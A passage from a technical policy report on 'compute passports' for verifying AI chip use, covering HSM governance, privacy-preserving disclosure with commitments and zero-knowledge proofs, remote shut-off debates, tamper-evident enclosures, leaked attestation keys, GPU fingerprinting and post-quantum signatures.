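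The chip's most interesting feature for a compute passport is its support for TDISP, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol. Without it, the server's operating system sits between a confidential virtual machine and its devices, so a hostile operator could redirect or alter requests. With TDISP, the CPU's security software locks the settings of the device's interface, and the virtual machine checks the device's certificates, measurements and settings before accepting it. The two then communicate over an encrypted link, and the device can access the virtual machine's protected memory. If someone changes the settings later, the interface goes into an error state and loses that access. A verifier in a confidential virtual machine could therefore use the HSM in the same server without letting the operator insert false passports.

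Customers could not yet do this in May 2026. Microsoft's announcement says that TDISP enables the binding, but its documentation says that the Integrated HSM does not support confidential virtual machines. The HSM also worked only with Windows and on certain general-purpose machines, none of which had a GPU. Microsoft said Linux support was coming soon. The Integrated HSM shows that a cloud company can put a signing device in every server, but it was not ready to support a passport on an AI cluster.

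### Who controls the HSM

The operator usually owns and administers the HSMs in its own building. This makes sense for an ordinary company, because the HSM protects the company's own secrets, but in a passport scheme it gives the party being checked control of the signing key. An HSM's administrators can typically create keys, decide which programs may use them, update the firmware and make backups. An operator with those powers could let a dishonest verifier program sign with a genuine key.

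The easiest remedy is to put the verifier's key in an HSM that the regulator controls, perhaps in another building or through a cloud service that gives the regulator administrative authority. The operator would send evidence and receive passports. But in a treaty between rivals, both sides might reject this arrangement, because whichever side controlled the HSM could forge damaging passports or refuse to issue any.

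They could split control instead. Suppose the HSM has five administrators, two from the operator, two from the regulator and one from a neutral body. If any three can approve a change, the neutral administrator can join either side and outvote the other. If a change needs four, it needs at least one person from each side:

2 + 1 = 3, which is fewer than 4.

The drawback is that either side can block any change, including an urgent firmware update. The rule would apply only to administrative actions, because routine signing has to be automatic, whether it runs at 68 signatures a second or one a minute.

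The same rule can protect a backup of the key. In a method invented by the cryptographer Adi Shamir, the administrators hide a secret s in a curve:

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ (mod p).

Here p is a large prime number, and a₁, a₂ and a₃ are random. The first administrator receives f(1), the second f(2), and so on. Any four values determine the curve and therefore its value at x = 0, which is s. Three values give no information about s, because for every possible s there is a curve that passes through all three points.

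Split control keeps either side from changing the rules alone, but the HSM still signs whatever the approved program sends. Both sides would need to agree on that program's hash and let the program use the key only after it passed attestation.

### Validation and interface standards

Buyers judge HSMs largely by FIPS 140-3, the American government's standard for cryptographic devices. It has four levels, and Level 3 requires strong resistance to tampering and key extraction. An independent laboratory tests a product, and a government programme then validates particular versions of it.

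This makes it risky to build passport functions into the HSM. A manufacturer could write firmware that refuses to sign a passport unless its number follows the last one, but the new firmware might have to be validated again before government agencies and banks would use it. An earlier draft of the IETF's evidence format mentions that some HSMs are slow to adopt new formats because of internal constraints or "validation difficulties". A passport scheme would be quicker to introduce if all the new logic were in the verifier's software and the HSM only signed hashes, as it already does.

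A regulator should also check claims about FIPS validation by looking up the exact model and firmware version in the public list kept by NIST, the American standards institute. Microsoft variously describes its Integrated HSM as "engineered to meet" Level 3, as meeting it and as validated to it, but only "validated" implies that someone else has tested the chip. An HSM's own report isn't enough either, because, as Fiset and colleagues explain, a device may run in a Level 3 mode even if its maker obtained validation only for Level 2 or never applied at all.

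Another problem is PKCS #11, the interface most programs use to talk to an HSM. OASIS's *PKCS #11 Specification Version 3.2* (2025), a committee draft, lists 104 functions for tasks such as generating keys, encrypting and signing, but none returns a signed statement from the HSM about itself or its keys. A program can read whether a key is local or has never been extractable, but the answer is unsigned, so an outsider has to trust the program that passes it on. The HSM can also list its validation certificates, but that list is unsigned too.

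HSM makers have filled the gap with their own tools, such as the one for Marvell's devices, but a regulator would need separate software for each. Fiset and colleagues want to replace these with one format, which was still a draft as of July 2026. It uses the same key properties as PKCS #11 and adds a nonce and the HSM's signature. The draft doesn't specify how evidence travels between machines, and its method for requesting evidence is optional, so two HSMs could follow the standard and still need different commands.

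The Key Management Interoperability Protocol (KMIP), which programs use to request keys from a central server, comes closer to what secure key release needs. Since version 1.2, it has let a server require attestation, send a nonce and check the client's response before granting a request. But versions up to 2.1 define only three types of attestation: a signed TPM report, an integrity report in a Trusted Computing Group format and a signed statement from another service. A client would have to send a GPU's report or a compute passport inside the third type or in a private extension, and the client and server would need to agree on how to interpret it.

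## Reporting use without exposing data or models

Confidential computing hides a job from the machine's operator, while a compute passport gives an outsider some facts about it. These aims are compatible because a regulator can apply most rules without seeing a job's contents. But even a passport without code, data or weights can reveal trade secrets, especially to someone who compares several passports.

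### What the fields give away

| Field in the example passport | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Period | When a lab starts and finishes its large training runs |
| Operator and licences | Little, since much of this is already public |
| Chips | Which jobs used the same hardware, and so may have the same customer |
| Location | A target for thieves, spies or a hostile army |
| Capacity | The largest job the operator could take on |
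| Customer | A business relationship that both sides may want to keep quiet |
| Customer's use | A product that the customer has not announced |
| Model | The size of the training run, the model's ancestry and where it is in use |
| Other use | How much capacity the operator has failed to sell |

Chip identifiers are permanent, so they link jobs over time. If a customer rents the same 1,024 chips in January under one company name and in April under another, anyone with both passports can guess that the companies are connected. Timing is revealing too. A lab that moves from many short jobs to one job on 3,072 chips is probably training its next major model, and rivals can use the end date to estimate roughly when to expect it.

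An exact compute total can expose the amount of training data. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. If a rival knew that Model A had 100 billion parameters and used all of them for every token, it could calculate

1.06 × 10²⁵ / (6 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.8 × 10¹³,

or about 18 trillion tokens.

A model hash doesn't reveal the weights, but it is the same wherever the model runs, so it shows which companies use the same model. If the hash of one developer's starting weights matches the hash of another's final weights, the first developer built on the second's work. A dataset hash also lets anyone with a copy of a suspected dataset check whether it was used.

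More detailed evidence of how a chip is used leaks more private information. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, an essay from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that performance counters could help a verifier check a declared job but have also let attackers recover secrets. This is possible because some operations affect the counters differently depending on the values they process.

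### Ways to disclose less

| Technique | What it hides | From whom | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals only | Individual jobs | Anyone who receives the report | Fails if only a few jobs make up the total |
| Yes-or-no answers | Exact figures | The regulator | Repeated questions can reveal the figure |
| Selective disclosure | Fields that a recipient doesn't need | Each recipient | Recipients can match their copies |
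| Group signatures | Which chip signed | The regulator and customers | Harder to trace a missing chip or cancel a stolen key |
| Checks inside a TEE | Code, data, models and test questions | The operator, and the developer and regulator from each other | Slower jobs, and trust in the hardware |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Any value the prover keeps secret | Everyone except the prover | Far more computation |

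Totals hide each customer's use best when many customers share a cluster. The example cluster has only two users. If it reported just its total of 1.27 × 10²⁵ FLOP, anyone who knew that Model A accounted for 9.6 × 10²⁴ could subtract that and find that the Singaporean customer used about 3 × 10²⁴.

A yes-or-no answer reveals less than a total, as long as the regulator can't keep asking. If it could choose a new limit each time, it could halve the range of possible totals with every question, and about 24 questions would be enough to find any total up to 10²⁵ FLOP to the nearest 10¹⁸. The rules should therefore fix the limits and the dates of the answers in advance. Daily answers would reveal the day on which a model crossed the threshold. The time taken to produce a proof can also leak information, and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) removed such leaks by padding each proof to a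 fixed duration.

With selective disclosure, the verifier makes each field a separate entry in a hash tree and signs the root. The operator can then show an export official the location and customer but only the hashes of the other fields. The verifier must hash each field together with a random number, called a salt. Otherwise the recipient could uncover a hidden country by hashing the name of every country. Two recipients could still tell that they have the same passport by comparing roots, so the verifier should issue each recipient a copy with fresh salts.

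Group signatures deal with the permanent chip identifiers. Every chip has its own private key, but one public key checks all their signatures, so a valid signature shows only that some registered chip signed. That creates a new problem, because one chip could sign 4,096 times and pass for a whole cluster. Direct anonymous attestation, a version of the method in the TPM standard, solves this with temporary pseudonyms. The regulator issues a label for each quarter, and software turns the label into a point P on an elliptic curve. A chip with private key d then includes the pseudonym

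K = dP

in its signature and proves that it calculated K correctly. A chip that signs twice in one quarter produces the same K, so the regulator can count distinct chips. The next quarter's label gives a different P, and nobody without the key can link the old pseudonym to the new one. This suits a compute threshold better than export control, since an export official needs to know which chip has gone missing.

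A TEE can run checks on material that two parties want to keep secret from each other. Baker and colleagues describe a program that both parties inspect beforehand and that receives the developer's model and the regulator's test questions in encrypted form. The program might return only "pass" or "fail", and it could let the tests run the model without reading its weights. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests of this kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that builds privacy software. Hiding the questions stops the developer from training the model to pass them, but the developer must then rely on the program's limits to stop the questions from extracting secrets.

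Some claims are too vague for a program to check. For these, Petrie and colleagues suggest that an inspector could read the records in a controlled room and take away only what they could remember. An AI agent might eventually replace the inspector and report only its conclusion.

### What zero-knowledge proofs cost

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret values in it. The prover first writes the calculation as a large set of equations and commits to the values by publishing a short fingerprint of them, which prevents the prover from changing them later. It then answers random challenges that a false set of values would almost certainly fail. For example, each entry in a matrix product is a sum, and a method called sumcheck can test a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n short rounds.

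The verifier's work is light, but the prover's is not. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, collected these figures for language models:

| What the proof covers | Model size (parameters) | Time to prove | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a 2,048-token prompt (zkLLM) | 13 billion | 13 minutes | One A100 GPU |
| One step of light fine-tuning (VeriLoRA) | 3–13 billion | 2–4 minutes | One A100 GPU |
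| Main operations in a 512-token test of a finished model (zkLLMPoT) | 13 billion | 131 seconds | One A100 GPU |
| Generating text (Attestable, a commercial system) | 31 billion | 0.019 seconds per token | One H100 GPU |

The systems use different security levels and number formats, so the rows are not directly comparable. Proofs are slow partly because AI chips are built for 8- and 16-bit numbers, while many proofs use numbers of about 256 bits. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value. Proving one light fine-tuning step for a 7-billion-parameter model uses about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, but the system handles one layer at a time so that the work fits on one 80-gigabyte GPU.

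The fine-tuning row is the most relevant to training. The proof took about 1,000 times as long as the step it proved. At that ratio, proving Model A's 90 days of training would occupy the same chips for almost 250 years.

Proofs about a finished model are more practical. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test data, so the developer can't adjust the model to pass. The computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on how long the training took. But the proof covers only the model's score, so it could support the passport's "test passed" claim but not its compute total.

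Proofs of inference are improving fastest. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* found that none of the four large AI services it studied offered zero-knowledge proofs, and estimated that the overhead for frontier models was orders of magnitude too high to be commercially viable. The Attestable figure of 53 tokens per second is fast enough for a chat, but it is for a mid-sized model handling one request at a time. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a framework for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 in which proof size and checking time stay constant, which helps the verifier more than the prover.

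A faster method checks a random sample of the calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one inference by a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, while the sampling method committed to the whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds. Sampling is less private, because each proof discloses the weights along the sampled path. It also gives a weaker guarantee. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, such methods can catch a provider that substitutes a different model, but protecting against one that invents the whole record is still a research problem.

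### Proving that a run stayed below 10²⁵ FLOP

Suppose the operator had trained Model B instead of Model A on the 3,072 chips, starting from random weights and using 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A European regulator wants proof that the total is below 10²⁵ FLOP. The operator doesn't want to reveal the exact total, which chips took part, or what the other 1,024 chips were doing.

A program in a TEE could read the chips' signed counts, add them up and report only that the total is below 10²⁵. The regulator would have to trust the TEE to add correctly. Commitments avoid this by letting the regulator add up the counts itself without seeing them.

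Each chip counts the operations it performed for Model B in units of 10¹⁸ FLOP, rounding up. To commit to a count x, it picks a random number r and computes

C = xG + rH,

where G and H are fixed points on an elliptic curve. The random r hides x completely. All 4,096 chips send a commitment, including the 1,024 that did no work on Model B and commit to zero. A commitment to zero looks like any other, so the regulator can't tell which chips took part. The chips use group signatures, and the regulator checks that it has 4,096 different pseudonyms.

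Adding commitments also adds the numbers inside them:

C₁ + C₂ = (x₁ + x₂)G + (r₁ + r₂)H.

The regulator can therefore add all 4,096 commitments to get a commitment to the total. If the 3,072 working chips average 3,125 units each, the hidden total is

3,072 × 3,125 = 9,600,000 units.

A total below the threshold is at most 9,999,999 units. The regulator subtracts the combined commitment from 9,999,999G, which leaves a commitment to the difference, 399,999. The operator, which has the counts and random numbers from its chips, then gives a range proof that this hidden difference lies between 0 and 2²⁴ − 1. It commits to each of the 24 binary digits and proves that every digit is 0 or 1 and that together they make up the difference. If the total were over the limit, the difference would be negative, and the curve's arithmetic would wrap it around to a number too large to write in 24 binary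 digits.

Each chip's count also needs its own range proof, because otherwise one tampered chip could commit to minus a million units and bring an illegal total below the limit. A chip running at its peak for 90 days would reach 7,776 units, so 13 binary digits are enough. Proving the roughly 53,000 digits for the whole cluster takes very little computation compared with the training. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* used range proofs similarly to show, without revealing the counts, that a training run had kept within quotas for different kinds of data.

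The regulator learns that the cluster has 4,096 chips and that Model B's declared total is below the threshold. It still has to take several things on trust:

- The chips counted honestly. A commitment hides a false count as well as a true one.
- The chips that committed to zero did not contribute to Model B. This depends on the software that labels each job.
- No unregistered chips took part.
- Model B started from random weights. If it didn't, the earlier total would have to enter the sum as another commitment.
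- Nobody knows how H relates to G. Someone who did could later claim that a commitment contained a different number. Deriving H from a hash of a public text prevents this.

Keeping the exact total secret also prevents the regulator from checking whether it is plausible given how much electricity the cluster used.

### Surveillance and abuse

These techniques limit what a regulator learns from each question, but they don't restrict which questions a government may ask. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* acknowledges that governments could use such hardware to increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activities. Once the chips can produce signed answers, a government could start by asking about the size of training runs and later ask which customers work on encryption or run chatbots for political groups.

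Petrie and colleagues concede that a global system for controlling compute would have "significant potential for abuse". They reply that chips limited to verification would give states no new power to coerce anyone, and that determined states can already conduct comprehensive surveillance. The second point is weak because surveillance that takes a state great effort threatens fewer people than a function built into every chip.

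In an essay that does not necessarily reflect MIRI's views, Gloria Z argues that privacy and the prevention of misuse need not conflict. She proposes monitoring the software instead of the users. Every request would pass through safety filters inside a TEE, and a second private system would review anything they flagged. Auditors would check, without reading anyone's conversations, that this software was running. The same audit could show that a government was not misusing an AI service for surveillance.

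That would keep staff and officials from browsing chats, which is an improvement over ordinary monitoring. But someone still has to decide what the filters flag, and a filter for political dissent could run in a TEE just as well as one for bioweapons. People would therefore need to be able to read and challenge the filter's rules, as well as confirm its hash.

Baker and colleagues consider verifying only activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, and suggest that a threshold of hundreds of thousands might be practical. Checking smaller jobs would mean intruding on small clusters and even consumer hardware. But a dangerous model might need only a few chips to run once someone has trained it. The November 2026 threshold for remote access under American rules is already lower, equivalent to about 750 of the example chips.

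They would also require several parties to approve any enforcement through the chips, so that no single government could use the chips against a rival. No one has built this yet. Ansari found no prototype of multi-party approval for training runs and listed unanswered questions, including who would choose the signatories and what would happen if one didn't respond.

### From reporting to shut-off

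A chip that only reports its use keeps running if it loses contact with the verifier, leaving a gap in the record, whereas a chip with a remote shut-off stops or slows down. The shut-off can't rely on a "stop" signal, because the owner controls the network connection and could block the signal. Petrie and colleagues conclude that the only reliable method is an expiring licence. A chip that only reports doesn't need such a licence, so reporting and remote shut-off are technically separate.

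On 31 July 2025, China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American export rules. Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) reports that the regulator claimed the chip had built-in tracking and remote shutdown technologies. According to Fortune (2025), the regulator demanded an explanation of "backdoor safety risks" and supporting documents. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) gives the protection of Chinese users' data as the reason for the summons and mentions calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. Those lawmakers wanted to stop smuggling, but their proposals made chips already on sale look suspect.

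Nvidia denied the claim the following month. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* states that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them. It compares such features to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip that let the government decrypt messages and turned out to have serious flaws. The comparison fits a hidden shut-off better than a passport, because a chip's signing key can't decrypt a customer's data. Nvidia did accept monitoring software that customers chose and controlled.

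Monitoring was optional for Nvidia's customers in 2025, but by late 2026 the company had announced that it would be mandatory for some of them. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia will require certain overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are, though the requirement is still only to report. The announcement came just before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify to Congress (Dille, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*, 2026).

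Other proposals have moved from reporting to control. TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* describes a 2025 plan by an American lawmaker to combine location checks with restrictions on starting the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that reliable location reports could help the authorities deactivate chips in countries under export controls. Petrie and colleagues give a technical reason to expect more of this. If a chip can check a claim by itself, it can probably also enforce a rule about it. A key broker that requires a passport before releasing a model's key already uses a report to control whether that model can run.

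The Chip Security Act is a counterexample so far. The March 2026 text that Rehman quotes calls for "reliable verification" of whether chips have been diverted, but not for a way to disable them. Reporting makes a shut-off easier to propose and add, but lawmakers still have to decide to require one.

An owner can test for an expiring licence by disconnecting a chip for longer than any reporting period and checking that it still runs at full speed. The result applies only to the current firmware, since an update could add a licence. Petrie and colleagues think it is probably infeasible, at least in early versions, to build a chip that accepts updates but rejects any that would force it to report to an authority. They suggest the best protection is a chip limited to verification, with no way to force an update on its owner. An owner could then refuse security fixes too, and the regulator could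 respond by no longer accepting passports from the old firmware.

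## Keeping the evidence trustworthy after installation

Designers of commercial attestation mostly assume that anyone with physical access to the machines is honest. A cloud customer may distrust a server's software but still relies on the cloud company to lock the building and vet the technicians. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) says that Nvidia's confidential computing mode covers basic physical attacks but not "sophisticated physical attacks". Researchers such as Chantasantitam and colleagues often make a similar distinction.

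A compute passport often has to treat the chips' operator as a suspect. The operator may keep the chips for years, so a chip that reported accurately when installed may not do so later.

### Three kinds of attacker

The protection a chip needs depends on who might attack it. Ansari sorts attackers into three tiers:

| Attacker | What it could realistically do | Assurance to aim for |
|---|---|---|
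| Company avoiding costs or reporting duties | Change poorly protected firmware, disguise jobs, exploit flaws in licence checks | Signed firmware, secure boot and a hardware root of trust, so that cheating costs more than complying |
| Well-funded group in a permissive country | Attack selected chips physically with commercially available tools | Physical hardening that also makes cheating cost more than complying |
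| State | Take chips apart in a specialised laboratory, or plant a backdoor during manufacture | Traces of tampering that inspectors can find |

High-end accelerators already have most of what the first row calls for, but the second row's requirements are harder to meet. Petrie's off-switch design uses security blocks of about 40,000 transistors each, and Ansari doubts that blocks this small leave enough room for protection against physical attacks. Makers of smartcards and payment terminals have found that such protection takes up space and power.

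An attacker's resources matter, but so does whether they mind getting caught. CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. The risk of discovery deters a covert attacker, who wants to stay in the scheme and appear compliant, but not an open one.

This distinction matters for a passport, which only reports how chips are used. An operator willing to cheat openly can stop producing passports, and physical protection on the chip cannot prevent that. Petrie and Aarne (2025) conclude in *Part II* of the FlexHEG reports, on technical options, that verification needs only an enclosure that shows signs of tampering. A scheme that restricts what chips may do in future needs an enclosure that also disables the chip before an attacker gets past the restriction.

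### Why inspection can make up for imperfect seals

Nobody has shown that a chip can withstand attack by a determined state. Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale with the highest FIPS 140 rating for physical security. Nobody has publicly broken any of them, but Petrie and Aarne still think states could probably defeat the best enclosures available.

Ansari therefore prefers hardware that shows signs of tampering, combined with inspections, to trying to make it perfectly tamper-proof. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear sites for signs that material has been diverted. The argument depends on scale, because although a state laboratory might alter one chip, altering thousands individually would be implausibly expensive and would give inspectors more chances to notice.

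The example cluster shows how this could work even with poor seals. Suppose the operator tampers with 51 of its 512 servers, about a tenth, which could hide roughly 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP over 90 days. Inspectors examine 50 servers at random, and their examination detects tampering only half the time. Each examination then has about a 5 per cent chance of exposing the operator, and the chance that at least one does so is

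1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92 per cent.

If the operator had tampered with only five servers, the chance would fall to about 22 per cent, but those servers could hide only a tenth as much computation.

The approach has two main weaknesses. First, inspectors learn of a violation only after it has happened. If they came once a year, the whole cluster could perform about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP between visits, five times the European threshold. Second, they need the operator's permission to enter. Ansari points out that the IAEA depends on the consent of its member states, and that chips, unlike nuclear material, give off no radiation that could reveal them at a border.

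The argument about scale also does not apply to a backdoor planted at the factory, since one change to the design could affect every chip in a production run. It does not apply to a stolen key either, because a thief can copy the key.

### When an attestation key leaks

In October 2025, researchers with physical access to servers recovered attestation keys from current Intel and AMD CPUs, which also undermined Nvidia's GPU attestation. According to The Hacker News (2025), the researchers said that some of the keys came from fully updated machines with trusted status. Current firmware therefore does not prove that a machine's key is safe.

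Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research does not change the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. However, in December 2025 AMD released fixes for a different flaw that also required physical access. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes these fixes as an extra layer of defence.

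Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected to the makers excluding physical attacks, arguing that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Excluding them is workable for a customer who trusts the cloud company's building, but a regulator who suspects the operator is worried about physical attacks. The passport's design has to make up for the gap in protection in several ways.

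NVIDIA can revoke a certificate only once someone knows or suspects that the key has leaked. The regulator must then decide which old passports to distrust. If inspectors found a server intact on 1 March and opened on 1 June, every report it signed in between is in doubt. With independent time stamps, the regulator can keep the reports signed before 1 March.

If a GPU's certificate lasts until the year 9999, a thief who steals the chip's key could use it until then. The regulator could issue its own certificate for each chip, valid for perhaps 90 days. But if the chip could renew it over the network by signing a request, a thief with the key could renew it too. Renewal has to depend on something the thief can't produce with the key, such as an inspector's confirmation that the seal is intact.

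A forged CPU report could still misidentify the software a server is running, even if the verifier checks the CPU and GPU together, as Intel recommends. The verifier should therefore tie each CPU key to one registered server and its eight GPUs, and reject the key if it appears anywhere else. An operator would then need 51 stolen keys, rather than one, to fake the reports of 51 servers, which would make large-scale cheating harder.

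**Site inspection.** Intel (2025) advises anyone relying on a platform to understand its physical protection, and says that owners can use platform certificates to show which machines they control. The certificates reassure a customer who trusts the owner, but a regulator who doesn't can only use them to identify which building to inspect.

### Sealed enclosures

An enclosure can surround a single chip, a circuit board, a server, a rack or a whole data centre. The simplest version uses tamper-evident seals and cameras, as nuclear inspectors do, and most data centres already have cameras. Inspectors shouldn't rely on seals alone, since Petrie and Aarne note that attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seal designs.

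A more advanced enclosure has a fine mesh of conductors in its walls. If someone breaks through, the mesh's electrical properties change, sensors detect the change, and the device erases its keys. A battery keeps the sensors working when the power is off. The chip can also send a regular "all OK" signal, so that inspectors know to visit it if the signal stops.

Another design needs no battery. It derives the signing key from the physical properties of the enclosure, using a physically unclonable function. Damage to the enclosure changes those properties, so the chip can no longer reproduce its key. But deriving the key can take seconds, so without active sensors this design may be too slow to stop some attacks.

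Some designs go further and permanently destroy the chip's circuits. A passport doesn't need this, and a false alarm would destroy an expensive accelerator. Manufacturers could also resist such designs, given that Nvidia opposes built-in controls that can disable its GPUs.

Cooling is difficult because a modern accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. If the wall goes between the chip and its cooler, it must be very thin and conduct heat well. If it goes around both, air or liquid must pass through it. Petrie and Aarne suggest letting air in through a metal foam that leaves no straight path to the chip, or sealing a loop of coolant inside and moving the heat across the wall.

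Repairs are another problem, since each opening of the enclosure gives the operator a chance to tamper. Suppose every accelerator has a 5 per cent chance of needing repair in a year. The chance that at least one in a sealed group needs it is then

1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34 per cent for a server of eight

1 − 0.95⁷² ≈ 98 per cent for a rack of 72.

The operator could put spare accelerators in each enclosure and leave the broken ones inside, or repair them under an inspector's supervision. Large enclosures are quicker to design because they don't have to fit a particular chip, but a single breach exposes everything inside.

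### The interlock between chip and network

An enclosure protects the hardware inside it, but something also has to record what the accelerator does. In the FlexHEG interlock design, the guarantee processor sits on the accelerator's data path, so all data and instructions have to pass through it or through a buffer it can read. The interlock monitors how data moves between accelerators, which matters because a single chip's share of a training run can look like ordinary matrix multiplication.

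With this design, inspectors don't need to understand the accelerator's circuits or trust its reports, as long as nothing can bypass the interlock. The interlock can also encrypt everything that leaves the enclosure so that only registered chips can read it.

The closer the interlock is to the chip, the more data it must handle. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption takes about 75 operations per byte. An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple 8-bit operations per second, so the cost as a share of its computing power is

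bytes per second × 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵).

| Traffic to encrypt | Data per second | Share of an H100's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Between the GPU and the rest of the server | 128 gigabytes | 0.5% |
| Between GPUs in the same server | 900 gigabytes | 3% |
| Between the GPU and its own memory | 3 terabytes | 11% |

Dedicated encryption circuits could do this work without taking time from the accelerator, and many network cards already have them. Petrie and Aarne therefore consider the network card the most promising place for an interlock that other companies could add to existing machines. The card already carries traffic between servers, and operators can replace it without redesigning the GPU. Amazon, for example, uses its own network cards in Nvidia's 72-GPU systems.

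Large cloud companies such as Amazon have built their security and networking around their own cards and may not want to give them up. A card at the edge of the server also misses the traffic among the GPUs inside. It could read the GPUs' memory directly to check what they are doing, but confidential computing mode currently blocks this, and a sophisticated operator might falsify the data on its way to the card. A sealed enclosure around the whole server would make such interference harder, so the interlock and the enclosure work best together.

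### Comparing chips with their design

Inspectors also need to know that the guarantee processor contains no backdoor. Its designers could publish the design, and inspectors could then compare it with scans of randomly selected chips. A backdoor added at the factory would be in every chip from that production run, so a single sufficiently detailed scan could reveal it. Chips altered one by one are harder to find. If 41 of the example cluster's 4,096 chips were altered, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them only about 45 per cent of the time.

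This method suits a small, open guarantee processor much better than a GPU. Outsiders have no complete GPU design to compare with the chip, and a GPU has tens of billions of transistors to check. Petrie and Aarne suggest simplifying the check by using FPGAs, programmable chips whose regular structure makes irregularities stand out. Alternatively, each device could contain three guarantee processors from different manufacturers, which would run the same program and decide by majority vote. A backdoor in one processor could not change the result alone, though using more suppliers also creates more chances for sabotage.

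### Fingerprints that need no stored key

If an attacker can steal a chip's key, a verifier might instead identify the chip by tiny manufacturing differences between chips of the same model, which are harder to copy than a key. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) used these differences to recognise individual GPUs.

The fingerprinting program makes the GPU's processing units race to read and increase a shared counter. The order in which they reach it varies from one GPU to another, and the program records that order over many rounds. The verifier supplies a random number, called a seed, that determines which threads take part and how long they wait. Each seed produces a different fingerprint, so the operator can't reuse an old response to answer a new challenge.

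Before the GPU is sold, someone runs the program with many seeds and stores the resulting fingerprints. Later, the verifier sends one of those seeds and looks for the stored fingerprint closest to the GPU's answer. Tee and Happel tested this on 24 rented H200s, running two seeds ten times each on every GPU (480 runs). A single run identified the right GPU 98.8 per cent of the time. When they ran the test twice and used the better match, accuracy rose to 100 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval: 98.5 to 100 per cent).

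That result is promising, but it comes from only 24 GPUs. The example cluster has 170 times as many, so it is more likely that two fingerprints will look alike. The test also always matched a GPU to the closest registered one. A real verifier would need a rule for deciding that a GPU matches none of them, or it would identify a substitute chip as the registered chip it most resembled.

Registration could take a while. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, and Tee and Happel used eight stored runs per seed. A daily challenge for five years would need 1,826 seeds, and therefore

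1,826 × 8 × 2.9 seconds ≈ 11.8 hours

of testing for each GPU. Weekly challenges would reduce this to less than two hours.

Timing is a more serious problem if the fingerprint is also meant to prove location. A variation of just 1 per cent in a 2.9-second run is 29 milliseconds, long enough for a signal to travel 2,900 kilometres through fibre and back. An operator who could make the program run slightly faster could use the time saved to hide that the chip had moved. Tee and Happel acknowledge this. They say researchers also have yet to show that fingerprints stay stable as GPUs age, move and change temperature, and that nobody can simulate a GPU well enough to answer in its place. For now, a fingerprint could help an on-site inspector notice a swapped chip, because that check doesn't depend on response time.

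### Replacing the signature algorithm

A scheme can also fail if its signature algorithm stops being secure. A sufficiently large quantum computer could derive an Nvidia chip's P-384 private key from the matching public key. The computer's owner could then forge the chip's reports without physical access to the chip.

A new mathematical attack on the P-384 curve could have the same effect without a quantum computer. Post-quantum signatures, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, rely on different mathematics, such as lattices or hash functions, so such an attack would not necessarily affect them.

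Changing signature algorithms can be harder on an accelerator than on a website, because a software update can't replace an identity key stored in fuses or a firmware-checking key stored in read-only memory. New firmware could create a post-quantum key and have the old key certify it. This works only while the old algorithm is still secure, because afterwards an attacker could forge the certification. Even then, the firmware check would still depend on the old algorithm. If the chip derived its new key from the old private key, anyone who recovered the old key could calculate the new one.

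New chips can avoid these problems by supporting both kinds of signature from the start. Caliptra 2.0, the open root of trust, includes a circuit called Adams Bridge that speeds up post-quantum calculations (Russinovich, 2024, *Securing Azure infrastructure with silicon innovation*), so a chip could sign its measurements with a post-quantum key without relying on software that loads later. This helps only on chips that contain Caliptra 2.0, and verifiers, certificates and HSMs would also have to support the new signatures.

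Post-quantum signatures are also larger. A signature made with ML-DSA, an American post-quantum standard, takes up to 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 for P-384. Signing a passport for every chip in the example cluster every minute for 90 days would produce about 2.5 terabytes of signatures instead of 51 gigabytes. Signing one hash tree per minute instead would reduce the post-quantum total to about 600 megabytes.

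Old passports also need protection, because Model A's total includes computation from an earlier period. Before attackers can break the old signature algorithm, a time-stamping service could sign the hashes of existing passports with a post-quantum key. Someone who later forged a passport with an old signature could not add it to that earlier record.

### Retrofitting or waiting for new chips

Some of these defences can go into existing data centres, while others have to wait for new chips. Petrie and Aarne compare the main routes:

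| Route | Time to deploy | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Software using existing secure hardware | Relatively fast | Weak against an operator with unrestricted physical access |
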